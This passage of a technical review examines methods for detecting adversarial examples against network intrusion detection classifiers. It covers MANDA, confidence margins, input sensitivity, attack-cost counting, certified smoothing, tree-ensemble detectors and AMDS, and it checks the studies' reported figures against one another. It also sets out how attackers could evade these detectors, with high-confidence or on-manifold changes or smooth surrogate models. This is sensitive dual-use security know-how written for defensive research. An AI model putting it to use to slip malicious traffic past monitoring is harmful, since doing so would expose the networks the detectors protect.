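That average could mislead, because two classes can be far apart on average and still have members close together, for example if both are long and thin and run side by side. The detector would also have to identify the relevant boundary before it could set the noise. With 12 attack types and benign traffic there are 78 pairs of classes, and the classifier's two highest confidences may not identify the right pair if someone has altered the input to mislead the classifier.

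It isn't clear whether anyone has tried this remedy on network traffic. The journal version's introduction lists adjusting the noise to each boundary as a contribution, but the results section uses constant noise and describes the adjustment as future work.

### Is the noise scale really to blame?

To check their explanation, Wang and colleagues trained three two-class models on CICIDS2017, each separating one type of attack from benign traffic, and attacked them with FGSM. DB recovered on all three:

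| Attack type separated from benign traffic | AUC | Caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.950 | 95% |
| Port scan | 0.917 | 91% |
| Distributed denial of service | 0.892 | 59% |

A single noise level is more likely to fit one boundary than several, so the recovery supports their explanation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DB alone had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97 against four attacks, even though the classifier had ten classes. A large number of classes is therefore not enough to make DB fail. The digits may be more evenly spaced than types of network traffic, but Wang and colleagues don't report the distances.

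Noise scale can't be the only cause, however, because DB did far better against CW than against FGSM on the same multi-class model, where the classes were equally far apart for both attacks. Overshooting the decision boundary probably explains much of that difference. At a 1% limit, FGSM succeeded on 73% of flows on CICIDS2017, compared with about 7% of records on NSL-KDD. If the detection tests on CICIDS2017 also used the 5% limit, and FGSM used most of it, the attack would have moved many flows several times as far as necessary, leaving them too far past the boundary for the noise to push them back across.

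The results from the two-class models are inconclusive because those models may also have been harder to fool. If FGSM needed a larger step to cross their boundaries, it would have overshot less, and DB would have improved for that reason too. A cleaner experiment would keep the multi-class model and the adversarial examples fixed and change only the noise.

### Noise that suits one feature may not suit another

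DB also adds noise with the same $\sigma$ to every feature. If one feature varies by thousands and another by hundredths, the same noise can be negligible for the first and far too large for the second. This is usually fixed by rescaling the features or making the noise proportional to each feature's variation.

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a set of decision trees that classifies traffic using entropy features, which describe how spread out a flow's values are. To imitate measurement errors, its experiments add noise to unaltered traffic in proportion to each feature's standard deviation.

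On NSL-KDD, noise of 5% of a standard deviation lowered the classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.978 to 0.891. Noise of 25% lowered it to 0.813. At 25%, F1 fell by 0.179 on CICIDS2017 but by only 0.046 on UNSW-NB15.

Nobody had tampered with this traffic, so a noise test in front of that classifier would presumably flag a lot of clean traffic or need a very high threshold. The right amount of noise also seems to depend on the dataset and features, even after rescaling, so a defender would have to tune it for each network and probably again whenever the classifier changed.

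### Later attempts to repeat the results

The figures for DB alone are several years old and come from one research group, which tested it on a very small neural network using datasets from 2009 and 2017. Two more recent studies tested MANDA again but report results only for the combined detector or its manifold part.

*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) placed MANDA in front of several two-class models, including one with the same 50-neuron design. For that model, MANDA's AUC against FGSM was 0.918 on UNSW-NB15, 0.890 on CICIDS2017 and 0.993 on CICDDoS2019, a collection of distributed denial-of-service traffic.

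These are respectable scores, but on CICIDS2017 Feinman and colleagues' older detector scored 0.990, well above MANDA, whereas Wang and colleagues had found MANDA ahead. Kumar and colleagues suggest that differences in preprocessing, implementation or data handling are responsible. The attacks also differed, since Kumar and colleagues let FGSM change features by up to 0.3. Changes that large may move flows far from any real traffic, which the older detector is designed to detect, and well past the decision boundary, where DB is of little use.

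The running times differ even more. Wang and colleagues report about 0.26 milliseconds per input each for DB, the manifold test and the two combined. Kumar and colleagues needed 50 minutes for 2,000 inputs, or 1.5 seconds each, more than five thousand times as long. They don't break the time down, so the noise test may account for little of it, but it isn't safe to assume that MANDA can keep up with a busy network without measuring its speed there.

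Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, tested MANDA on data from electric-vehicle charging stations and clean-room sensors. The datasets have only 6 and 11 features and don't contain network traffic. The attacks came from a surrogate model, and the targets included four tree-based models and two neural networks. MANDA's F1 scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.44 on the charging data and from almost 0 to 0.57 on the sensor data.

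Meskini and colleagues also ran the manifold test alone, so their results give an indirect idea of what the noise score adds. Across 48 combinations of dataset, model and attack, the combined detector had a higher F1 than the manifold test only four times, all with the same model on the sensor data. This is discouraging for DB, but F1 depends on where each detector sets its cutoff, and the two set theirs differently. The noise score may therefore contain useful information that is lost at the combined detector's cutoff.

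## Other ways to measure closeness

The noise test runs the classifier many times for every flow and requires choosing a noise strength. Researchers have tried several other measures of closeness. The one that needs the least computation uses only the confidences the classifier already computes.

### The classifier's own confidence

At the decision boundary, the two highest confidences tie. A defender can therefore take the top-two margin, which is the highest confidence minus the second highest, and flag a flow when the margin is small. Another option is to flag flows whose confidences have high entropy:

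$$H(x) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when the classifier puts all its confidence in one class, and it grows as the confidence spreads over more classes.

With two classes, margin and entropy rank all flows in the same order, but with more classes the rankings can differ. Suppose a six-class classifier gives one flow confidences of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and 0 for the other three classes. It gives a second flow 0.50 for one class and 0.10 for each of the other five. The first flow is almost on a boundary, with a margin of 0.01, while the second has a margin of 0.40. But the first has an entropy of 1.07 bits and the second 2.16, so an entropy test would flag the wrong flow first. Margin seems the better choice because a minimum-distance attack that turns one attack type into "benign" ends in a near-tie between two classes.

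Both scores take almost no computation, but neither has a fixed relation to distance. The earlier classifier, with score $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, assigns 98.2% confidence to the flow that FGSM left 0.8 past the boundary. Multiplying the weights and threshold by ten does not move the boundary, but it raises the confidence so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly 100%.

This is a calibration problem. A calibrated classifier is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, but many classifiers are overconfident. If a two-class classifier overstates its confidence evenly, flows keep their ranking until the scores start rounding to 1, and a threshold set from clean traffic scores shifts to match. Uneven overconfidence is worse because a classifier may be very confident in regions where it saw little training data, and an attacker's traffic that lands there will look safer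 than ordinary traffic.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, show this happening, though on eight datasets that don't include network traffic. Their "ambiguity" score for two classes is $1 - |2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the confidence in one of them, so it is 1 on the boundary and 0 at full confidence. They made three sets of adversarial examples. The first contained the closest possible ones, and the other two allowed changes of two and five times the median change in the first.

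Ambiguity detected the closest adversarial examples on every dataset, but it mostly did worse as the changes grew. On the small phoneme dataset, the average score was 0.017 for clean inputs, 0.68 for the closest adversarial examples, and only 0.008 for those with the largest changes. For the last group, the AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing.

Dividing the gap between the logits by how steeply it changes with the input gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary that stays the same when all the logits are scaled by the same factor. In the example, the estimate is $4/5 = 0.8$, which is the true distance, and multiplying all the weights by ten gives $40/50$, which is also 0.8. DeepFool uses this calculation for its steps. The estimate is exact only when the boundary is flat.

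The boundary between two classes is flat in a neural network's last hidden layer, whose outputs the network uses to compute its logits. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) calculated exact distances to the boundaries in this layer for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One test photograph was 2.494 from the nearest boundary, while its adversarial version was 0.0001 away. A simple threshold on this distance caught every adversarial image in the dataset.

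Yousefzadeh also reports that unaltered photographs often lie very close to a boundary when distance is measured in pixels, so this kind of closeness is a poor sign of tampering. The MANDA paper claims that few correctly classified clean inputs lie near the boundary, but a defender would want to check this on their own traffic. Measuring distance in the hidden layer may help if clean inputs lie farther from the boundary there. It won't help against attacks that also go well past the boundary in that layer, which Yousefzadeh leaves to future research.

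### Input sensitivity

Near the boundary, a small change to the input can raise the classifier's loss a lot. Li and colleagues define input sensitivity as the length of the gradient of the loss, calculated as if the predicted label $\hat{y}$ were correct:

$$S(x, \hat{y}) = \left\| \frac{\partial L(x, \hat{y})}{\partial x} \right\|_2$$

With two classes, this sensitivity equals $(1 - p)$ times the steepness of the logit gap, where $p$ is the confidence in the predicted label. The steepness is 5 everywhere in the example, so the sensitivity is 2.5 on the boundary, 0.09 for the flow that is 0.8 past it, and about 0.0002 for the unaltered malicious flow at distance 2.

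For a linear classifier, sensitivity contains the same information as confidence and has the same calibration problem. For a neural network, sensitivity adds information because the slope varies from place to place. At a given confidence, a steeper slope means that the boundary is closer and sensitivity is higher. But if the slope is steep enough for confidence to reach 1, sensitivity falls to zero even at a short distance. Li and colleagues also measure distance in the last hidden layer, and their derivation shows only that closer inputs usually have larger gradients.

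Their sensitivity detector is a small neural network that reads the whole gradient, and they trained it on both clean images and adversarial examples. It therefore needs attacks to learn from, unlike a simple threshold on $S$. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 20 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Attack | AUC of the sensitivity detector |
|---|---|
| DeepFool, CW and DDN | 0.98–1.00 |
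| FGSM | 0.95–0.99 |
| PGD, any wrong label | 0.86–0.89 |
| PGD, a chosen wrong label | 0.64–0.72 |

DDN, like DeepFool and CW, looks for a small straight-line change. The detector did worst against PGD, which often overshoots the boundary.

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. An attack now succeeded only if it both fooled the classifier and got past the detector. With a chosen label, PGD succeeded every time on MNIST and DDN succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. FGSM was the most successful attack on ImageNet, working 57% of the time. CW without a chosen label succeeded less than 1% of the time on each of the three datasets.

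Such large differences probably have more to do with the attacks than with the detector. If one attack can get past a detector every time, the failure of another does not protect the defender, so the highest success rate matters much more than the average.

Measuring sensitivity takes one extra gradient calculation per flow, far less computation than running the classifier on many noisy copies of the flow. Like distance, sensitivity depends on the units of the features.

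### Attacking every input to see how fast it flips

A defender can also attack each incoming input and count the steps until its label changes. An input just past the boundary should flip back within a few steps. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector called A2D based on this idea.

The A2D paper first tested whether adversarial images lie closer to the decision boundary using CLEVER, a method that estimates the smallest change needed to flip a label. On MNIST, the average CLEVER score was 3.56 for clean images, 0.11 for images altered by FGSM, and 0.0004 for those altered by CW. The gap between clean and FGSM images was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the averages were 0.39 and 0.27. CLEVER took about 450 seconds per MNIST image and 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, so A2D counts attack steps instead, which is faster.

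The attack has to work in repeated steps, which rules out FGSM. Zhao and colleagues also dropped CW, because its search for the smallest change made the step count unstable. They used JSMA, standard BIM, a second version of BIM that limits straight-line distance, and a slower attack called DBA that uses only predicted labels. One version of the detector compares an input's step counts with those of known clean and adversarial examples. Another uses clean examples alone and flags inputs whose label changes in unusually few steps.

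With BIM as the measuring attack, the AUC was at least 0.98 on MNIST and 0.97 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it varied with the classifier. For a classifier with only 80.3% accuracy, the AUC was 0.998 against CW but 0.71 against FGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this classifier's clean images were also easy to attack, so they took about as many steps to attack as the altered ones.

The version that needs only clean examples gave these results with BIM:

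| Dataset | Adversarial examples caught | Clean inputs flagged | Average queries, adversarial | Average queries, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | about 10% | 16 | 148 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | up to 26% | 14 | 65 |
| ImageNet | 95.2% | about 10% | 1 | 4 |

Clean inputs take the most work to check because they take the longest to flip, and most network inputs are clean. DBA needed between 319 and 744 queries per clean image. Zhao and colleagues propose stopping once an input has gone enough steps without flipping to count as clean, which would save work without changing any decisions.

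All of these tests used images, and detection could be harder on network traffic. In the MANDA experiments on CICIDS2017, the CW attack got every malicious flow classified as benign by changing each feature by at most 1% of its range. If unaltered malicious flows change label that easily, their step counts may not differ much from those of altered ones.

One of the two adaptive attacks that Zhao and colleagues considered would add the detector's step count to the attacker's objective. They did not try this attack, which they called infeasible because the count has no gradient and the attacker would have to run attacks inside an attack. The missing gradient is a weak reason for confidence because, as they note, attackers have broken many other defences by replacing a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation.

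A2D was also tested against the CW attack with $\kappa$ raised from 0 to 20. On MNIST, raising $\kappa$ to 8 increased the average number of steps needed to flip an altered image's classification from 1 to 43, while the straight-line distance between the original and altered images grew only from 1.71 to 2.53. A2D still caught every altered image up to $\kappa = 15$ and missed about 3% at $\kappa = 20$.

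The test may have stopped just before the attack began to work. If the step count kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 105 at $\kappa = 20$. On another MNIST classifier, Zhao and colleagues set the detector's threshold at 122 steps, which the attack would pass at a $\kappa$ of about 23. The attacker could also have changed the inputs more, since the test allowed a straight-line change of 8.4 and the change at $\kappa = 20$ was only about twice as large as at $\kappa = 0$.

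On CIFAR-10, combining A2D with a classifier trained on adversarial examples cut CW's success rate from 72% to zero at $\kappa = 0$ and kept it at or below 3% at higher settings. But this test limited the change to 1.6 to keep it invisible to people. Changes to a network flow don't need to be invisible to people, so an attacker can alter it as much as the attack itself allows. We can therefore infer little about intrusion detection from this result.

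### Certified distance

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that counting steps does not, since a better attack might change the same input's label in fewer steps. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which labels many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label.

Let $p$ be a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the most common label. For normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, no change with a straight-line length below

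$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. This is the earlier noise formula turned round to give a distance. For a flat boundary, $R$ approaches the true distance as the number of copies grows. For a curved boundary the true distance may be larger.

The number of copies limits how large $R$ can be. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, then at 99.9% confidence $R$ is $3.2\sigma$, however far away the boundary is. With 100 copies, it is $1.5\sigma$. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 10,000 copies, $R$ would typically be about 0.77 for the altered flow at distance 0.8, and at most 1.6 for the clean flow at distance 2.

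One could flag flows with a small certified distance $R$ as near the boundary. But a small $R$ may only mean that the estimate is loose, although a large one does prove that the boundary is far away. More importantly, the certificate shows only that the label is stable, so a high-confidence attack that puts a flow deep in the benign region would get a large $R$ for the wrong label.

Ordinary smoothing also suits traffic poorly because it guarantees the same distance in every feature. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind MANDA, address this in *BARS* by learning a separate noise distribution for each feature. BARS first adjusts the relative strength of the noise across features so that the noisy copies gather near the boundary, and then adjusts the overall strength. This gives each feature its own certified distance, and BARS reports the average of these distances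 as the size of the region.

Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one feature and 1 in another, and 97.7% of the noisy copies get the same label. Ignoring sampling error, the certificate covers a change of 0.2 in the first feature or 2 in the second, but not both at once. The average of these two limits is 1.1, nearly all of it from the second feature. A flow could therefore have a large average even though a tiny change to one sensitive feature might flip its label.

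BARS produced larger guaranteed regions than earlier methods on three traffic analysis systems. Kitsune learns patterns of benign traffic and flags traffic that deviates from them, CADE detects classes of traffic missing from its training data, and ACID sorts malicious traffic into known classes. BARS also cut the delay by 99% on average compared with methods that calculate the distance exactly.

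Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, extend the region by also using the gradient of the smoothed classifier. They test normal, Laplace and uniform noise, and certify distances under three measures of change. Each certificate uses 100 noisy copies to choose the label, then another 10,000 to certify the distance. On data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, MARS certified larger distances than BARS for all nine combinations of training set and traffic class that they report. The average gain was 12.2%, but this includes a 93.7% gain for SSH password guessing. The other eight gains averaged only about 2%.

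MARS's separate distances for each feature also showed that ACID was most sensitive to the time between packets. Attackers can change that time by waiting, and ordinary network delays change it too, so a near-boundary test on such a classifier might not reliably distinguish attacks from ordinary delays.

Both methods are mainly for certifying classifiers rather than detecting tampering, though BARS lists awareness of evasion attacks among its five uses. Their numbers measure the size of the guarantee and the accuracy of the classifier, so they can't be compared with the detection rates above. Their distances also apply to features. *CertTA*, a more recent paper by Yan, Liu and colleagues, deals with changes to the packets themselves, such as padding, delays and inserted dummy packets.

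### Decision trees

Many intrusion detection classifiers are random forests or boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends at a leaf, which determines the tree's output. A small change to a feature either sends the flow to a different leaf or has no effect, so there is no useful gradient. This rules out input sensitivity and most versions of A2D, though DBA would still work because it needs only labels.

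Devos and colleagues say that methods that examine an input's neighbourhood also do poorly on trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps. This could help explain MANDA's weak results on charging-station and sensor data, where most of the target models were tree-based.

Confidence scores still work on trees, and computing ambiguity took Devos and colleagues between 0.016 and 0.042 milliseconds per input. To measure the true distance to the boundary, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the nearest input that gets a different label. They write the trees' tests as constraints in an optimisation problem and use a solver to find the answer. They used the method to attack handwritten-digit classifiers and make them more robust, but the same distance could serve as a near-boundary test. The defender would have to solve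 an optimisation problem for every flow, which could be slow for a large ensemble. Their faster method doesn't guarantee that the input it finds is the nearest.

Devos and colleagues' own detector, OC-score, compares the leaves an input reaches with those reached by correctly classified training examples that have the same predicted label. The score is the number of trees in which the input reaches a different leaf from the closest matching example, so an unusual combination of leaves gets a high score. Many such combinations are possible. On a housing dataset with eight features and 20,600 examples, an ensemble of only eight trees had 385,214 possible combinations.

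OC-score did best overall in Devos and colleagues' tests and, unlike ambiguity, stayed steady as the changes grew. It doesn't measure closeness to the boundary, so going further past the boundary doesn't automatically defeat it. An attacker who knows about it could instead look for a common combination of leaves with the wrong label, and Devos and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may inspire new attacks. OC-score took between 0.002 and 0.97 milliseconds per input, longest on the largest datasets.

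### How the measures compare

Of the studies in this table, only BARS and MARS used network traffic.

| Measure | What it needs | Work per input | Main weakness | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, entropy or ambiguity | Confidences | Almost none | Confident errors far past the boundary | Ambiguity: images and other non-traffic data (Devos and colleagues) |
| Input sensitivity | Gradients | One gradient | PGD, and attackers who know the detector | Images (Li and colleagues) |
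| Attack cost | Gradients, or labels alone for DBA | 4 to 352 queries for a clean image with gradients, 319 to 744 with DBA | High-confidence attacks, and clean inputs that flip easily | Images (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Certified distance | Labels of noisy copies | About 10,000 runs in MARS | Can certify a wrong label | Network traffic, as a certificate (BARS, MARS) |
| Exact distance for trees | The trees | One optimisation problem | Probably slow for large ensembles | Images, for attack and hardening (Kantchelian and colleagues) |
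| OC-score | The trees and training data | Up to about 1 millisecond | Common leaf combinations with the wrong label | Images and other non-traffic data (Devos and colleagues) |

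## Combining closeness with other signs of tampering

Measures of closeness can miss adversarial flows that end well past the decision boundary, so several detectors add evidence that doesn't depend on distance from the boundary. MANDA, for example, combines DB with its manifold test.

### A second opinion on the class

A malicious flow with a few small changes should still look more like other malicious flows than like benign ones, even if the classifier now labels it benign. Wang and colleagues therefore build a second model, called a manifold model, that assigns flows to classes by their similarity to known samples. They flag a flow when the two models disagree.

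The manifold model uses label spreading, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2004. It links pairs of samples, with stronger links between closer ones. Each sample then repeatedly takes on part of its neighbours' labels, while samples with known labels also keep part of their own:

$$F \leftarrow \alpha S F + (1-\alpha) Y$$

Here $Y$ contains the known labels, $F$ the current estimates and $S$ the strengths of the links. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much each sample's estimate depends on its neighbours. Labels spread along chains of similar samples, so two flows at opposite ends of a long, curved cluster can get the same label even if they are far apart.

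The CICIDS2017 training set has 1,933,420 flows, which make almost two trillion pairs. Wang and colleagues presumably used a sample or linked only near neighbours, but they don't say which, and the choice affects both speed and accuracy.

For each flow, the manifold model returns a vector of confidences $p$ and the classifier returns its own vector $q$. The test measures their disagreement with

$$\text{score}_1 = \|p\| + \|q\| - \|p + q\|$$

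This is twice the DB formula applied to two vectors, except that the vectors now come from two models instead of from noisy copies.

Suppose each vector lists the confidence in "benign" and then in "malicious". If $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.8, 0.2)$, the models agree, and the score is $0.9055 + 0.8246 - 1.7263$, or about 0.004. If $p$ is instead $(0.1, 0.9)$, the two lengths stay the same but the length of the sum falls to 1.4213, so the score rises to 0.31. With two classes, the maximum is 0.59, which occurs when the models assign full confidence to opposite labels.

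The score also depends on how confident the classifier is in the wrong label. With $p$ still at $(0.1, 0.9)$, a flow on the boundary, where $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, scores only 0.09, while a flow deep in the benign region, where $q = (0.99, 0.01)$, scores 0.48. The manifold test should therefore be weakest just past the boundary, where DB is strongest, which is a good reason to combine them.

It is also weak where the classes overlap. If the manifold model returns $(0.5, 0.5)$ because malicious and benign samples surround the flow, even a fairly confident classifier output of $(0.8, 0.2)$ gives a score of only 0.06.

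Mistakes on unaltered traffic can also trigger the test. If the classifier labels an unaltered malicious flow benign and the manifold model labels it malicious, MANDA wrongly reports tampering. That counts as a false positive, but the defender would probably still want the alert, since the flow is malicious.

The success of this test is hard to reconcile with another of Wang and colleagues' results. They also tested the NSL-KDD adversarial examples on a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a record by the most similar training records. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 33% for FGSM, 38% for BIM and 51% for CW. Many altered records therefore had neighbours of the wrong class, yet the manifold model, which also relies on neighbours, supposedly still recognised nearly all of them. This may be because label spreading takes more of the data's structure into account. The manifold model's own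 accuracy on altered records would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

### Joining the two scores

MANDA combines the scores with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each one and turns the weighted sum into a probability of tampering:

$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 \text{score}_1 + w_2 \text{score}_2)}}$$

With invented weights of $-3$, 10 and 15, a clean flow with a manifold score of 0.004 and a DB score of 0.001 gets a probability of 5%. A flow on the boundary, with scores of 0.09 and 0.21, gets 74%, mostly because of DB. A flow deep in the benign region might score 0.48 and 0.001 and get 86%, almost entirely because of the manifold test.

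Each test can run alone with a threshold set from clean traffic, but learning the weights requires adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues create these from the clean training data, compute both scores for altered and clean inputs, and fit the regression to those scores. They criticise Feinman and colleagues' detector for needing many adversarial examples. MANDA partly shares this drawback, but it probably needs far fewer because it learns only three numbers.

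The weights also depend on which attacks were used for training. Training on minimum-distance attacks would make the regression weight DB heavily, and high-confidence attacks can avoid DB. Wang and colleagues don't specify which attacks they used. If they trained and tested on the same attacks, the results may be better than a defender could expect against an unfamiliar one.

### How much closeness adds

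The manifold test already works well alone, so it is a useful baseline for the full combination. On NSL-KDD, Wang and colleagues report the share of adversarial examples each detector catches at a 5% false-positive rate. On CICIDS2017, they report how much clean traffic each detector would flag to catch 95% of adversarial examples.

| Attack | NSL-KDD, caught by manifold test | NSL-KDD, caught by MANDA | CICIDS2017, clean flagged by manifold test | CICIDS2017, clean flagged by MANDA |
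|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.0% | 92.9% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| BIM | 98.4% | 98.0% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| CW | 98.4% | 95.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

Adding DB made detection slightly worse on NSL-KDD but cut false positives on CICIDS2017 by a quarter to a third. This is surprising, since DB alone did much worse on CICIDS2017. But a weak signal can still help if it catches examples that the stronger one misses, and the manifold score is low for flows close to the boundary.

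The change in AUC from adding DB depends on the attack:

| Attack | NSL-KDD | CICIDS2017 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.003 | −0.015 | −0.002 |
| BIM | +0.001 | −0.012 | +0.002 |
| CW | +0.005 | +0.012 | +0.005 |

Closeness helped against CW on all three datasets and hurt against FGSM on all three. This fits DB's better results against CW when it ran alone. Most of the changes are small enough that they could be noise, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, but the pattern is consistent. Meskini and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because adding DB rarely helped in their tests.

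The best-known figure for MANDA, a 98.41% detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate, seems to be a mistake. It appears in the abstract, and the introduction gives it as the result against CW. But in the results table, MANDA catches 95.93% of CW examples, and 98.41% is the manifold test's result against BIM. The conference version by Wang and colleagues has the same claim and the same table, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. The table is probably more reliable because it is more detailed, so the correct figure for MANDA against CW is probably 95.93%.

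### Attacks that stay inside the manifold

The manifold test relies on altered malicious traffic still looking malicious. Wang and colleagues partly guarantee this by definition. If a flow has moved away from the malicious manifold and close to the benign one, they treat it as a new benign flow with no attack impact.

A flow can lie inside the benign manifold and still do harm, because the features describe only part of what it does. For example, a flow that steals files could have the same packet sizes and timing as a routine backup. The manifold model and the classifier would then both classify it as benign, so the manifold test would miss it.

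Al-Fawa'reh, Abu-khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *On and off the manifold*, show how an attacker might create such traffic for industrial networks. Their attack uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input to a short code and tries to rebuild the input from that code. The attack alters traffic by changing its code, so that the result blends in with normal network behaviour. Small changes to the code tend to produce plausible combinations of features, while changes to individual features can easily produce combinations that never occur.

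The attack cut the share of malicious traffic caught by a deep neural network from 99.72% to 41.5%. For a deep reinforcement learning model, which learns from rewards, the share fell from 95.6% to 63.94%.

An "on-manifold" altered flow can lie on either the malicious or the benign manifold. If it stays on the malicious manifold but the classifier labels it benign, MANDA's manifold test should catch it. The test fails if the flow moves onto the benign manifold, as we would expect it to in an attack that imitates normal behaviour. This conclusion is an inference from how the test works, since Al-Fawa'reh and colleagues tested other systems.

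Their own defence, which also uses autoencoders, caught 94% of these attacks against the neural network and 92% against the reinforcement learning model. Al-Fawa'reh and colleagues followed this with *Detection of on-manifold adversarial attacks via latent space transformation* (2025), in which they apply a reversible transformation to the compressed codes and look for changes in the codes' entropy. They report that this works better than existing defences on KDD99, the older dataset from which NSL-KDD derives, and on X-IIoTID, an industrial dataset.

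There may be ways to detect attacks inside the manifold, but the evidence comes from recorded traffic. In the thesis *Towards trustworthy intrusion detection systems*, Al-Fawa'reh (2026) acknowledges that all the results come from static datasets and that a live network would need continued monitoring and recalibration.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and distance from benign traffic

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, combine three signals from a group of six classifiers, four of which use decision trees. The system, also called AMDS, computes:

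- the entropy of the six classifiers' averaged confidences, which is usually high near a boundary
- the disagreement between the classifiers, measured by how much their confidences in each class vary
- an anomaly score, the flow's Mahalanobis distance from the average benign training flow

Disagreement between classifiers is also related to closeness, because their boundaries are in slightly different places and a flow between those boundaries gets different labels. Mahalanobis distance instead measures how unusual a flow is compared with the normal spread of benign traffic, taking into account which features usually change together. If longer connections normally carry more bytes, a long connection with very few bytes gets a high score even when neither value is unusual alone.

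AMDS rescales each signal to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights come from adversarial examples, as in MANDA. Olukola and Rahimi tested the system on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using five gradient-type attacks and two simple changes to the traffic, injection (adding random noise) and morphing (shifting every feature by a small fixed amount).

Used individually, the three signals had AUCs between 0.138 and 0.549. The signal with an AUC of 0.138 is informative, but it usually ranks clean traffic as more suspicious than altered traffic. Reversing it would give an AUC of 0.862, so this result doesn't support Olukola and Rahimi's conclusion that no single signal is good enough. They don't say which signal it was. If it was entropy or disagreement, the classifiers' predictions were more certain for altered traffic than for clean traffic, which is the opposite of what a near-boundary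 test relies on.

They report an AUC of 0.971 for a single set of "generic" weights learned across all the attacks, but in a later comparison the same weights average only 0.579 over seven attacks. Mixing the attacks can't explain the gap. When all the attacks face the same clean inputs, the AUC for the mixture is an average of the separate AUCs, weighted by the number of examples of each attack, so it can't exceed the highest of them, which was 0.967 for morphing. The 0.971 must come from different data or a different calculation, and 0.579 seems the fairer summary of the generic weights.

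The main version of AMDS works in two stages. If a flow's anomaly score is above 0.5, AMDS assumes that the change was noise or morphing and uses weights suited to those. Otherwise it uses weights suited to gradient attacks. This raised the average AUC to 0.942:

| Attack | Generic weights | Weights fitted to that attack | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.545 | 0.743 | 0.943 |
| PGD, limit on each feature | 0.552 | 0.759 | 0.943 |
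| PGD, limit on straight-line distance | 0.218 | 0.502 | 0.885 |
| CW | 0.565 | 0.748 | 0.945 |
| SPSA | 0.551 | 0.758 | 0.943 |
| Injection | 0.652 | 0.896 | 0.966 |
| Morphing | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.971 |

SPSA is an attack that estimates gradients from queries.

The improvement against gradient attacks is hard to explain. The weights for gradient attacks, which average the weights fitted to individual attacks, have a reported AUC of 0.702. Weights chosen to give the best AUC against FGSM reached only 0.743, so an averaged version shouldn't reach 0.943 on the same data. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the averaged weights capture structure shared by related attacks. This could help a little on new data, but it doesn't seem enough to explain a gain of 0.2.

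The detection rates are much worse than these AUCs suggest. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate on validation data. AMDS then flagged 2.4% of FGSM examples and 1.8% of PGD examples with a limit on the change to each feature, which is less than flagging 10% of all traffic at random would catch. It flagged 14.0% of PGD examples with a limit on straight-line distance.

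These results also conflict with the AUCs. A detector that catches 2.4% of adversarial examples at a 10% false-positive rate can't have an AUC above about 0.90, even if it catches all of them at every higher false-positive rate. An AUC of 0.943 would be possible only if the threshold flagged less than 6% of clean test traffic, or if the two results describe different parts of the system.

The second explanation is plausible, because AMDS doesn't examine every flow. It immediately passes flows with an averaged confidence above 0.85 and a disagreement below 0.15, and 76.5% of the samples left the system at this point. Every flow probably meets the disagreement condition, because with six classifiers and seven classes the formula can't give a value above about 0.14 unless AMDS rescales it. An attacker who makes the classifiers confident of the wrong label could then avoid the other checks, however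 unusual the traffic looked.

The low detection rates may also be partly harmless. The ordinary group of classifiers, without AMDS, still labelled 95.9% of the FGSM examples correctly, and missing examples that don't fool the classifiers does little harm. But including these failed attacks makes the results hard to compare with MANDA's, which cover only successful ones.

### Why the adaptive test of AMDS is weak evidence

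Olukola and Rahimi also tested two adaptive attacks designed with full knowledge of AMDS. Both aimed to lower its suspicion score while causing a misclassification. The first started from benign samples and searched in random directions, succeeding 2.1% of the time. The second started from FGSM examples and followed estimated gradients, succeeding 4.2% of the time. Neither attack lowered the suspicion score.

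Olukola and Rahimi suggest that lowering all three signals while keeping the wrong label may impose conflicting demands. That might make a large reduction difficult, but a reduction of exactly 0.0% looks more like a failed search. The anomaly score changes smoothly with the features, and an attacker who knows the formula can lower it by moving a flow towards the benign average. Random steps should also sometimes lower the total score. The decision trees' lack of useful gradients may have hindered the search, but an attacker could use larger steps or train a smooth model to imitate the trees.

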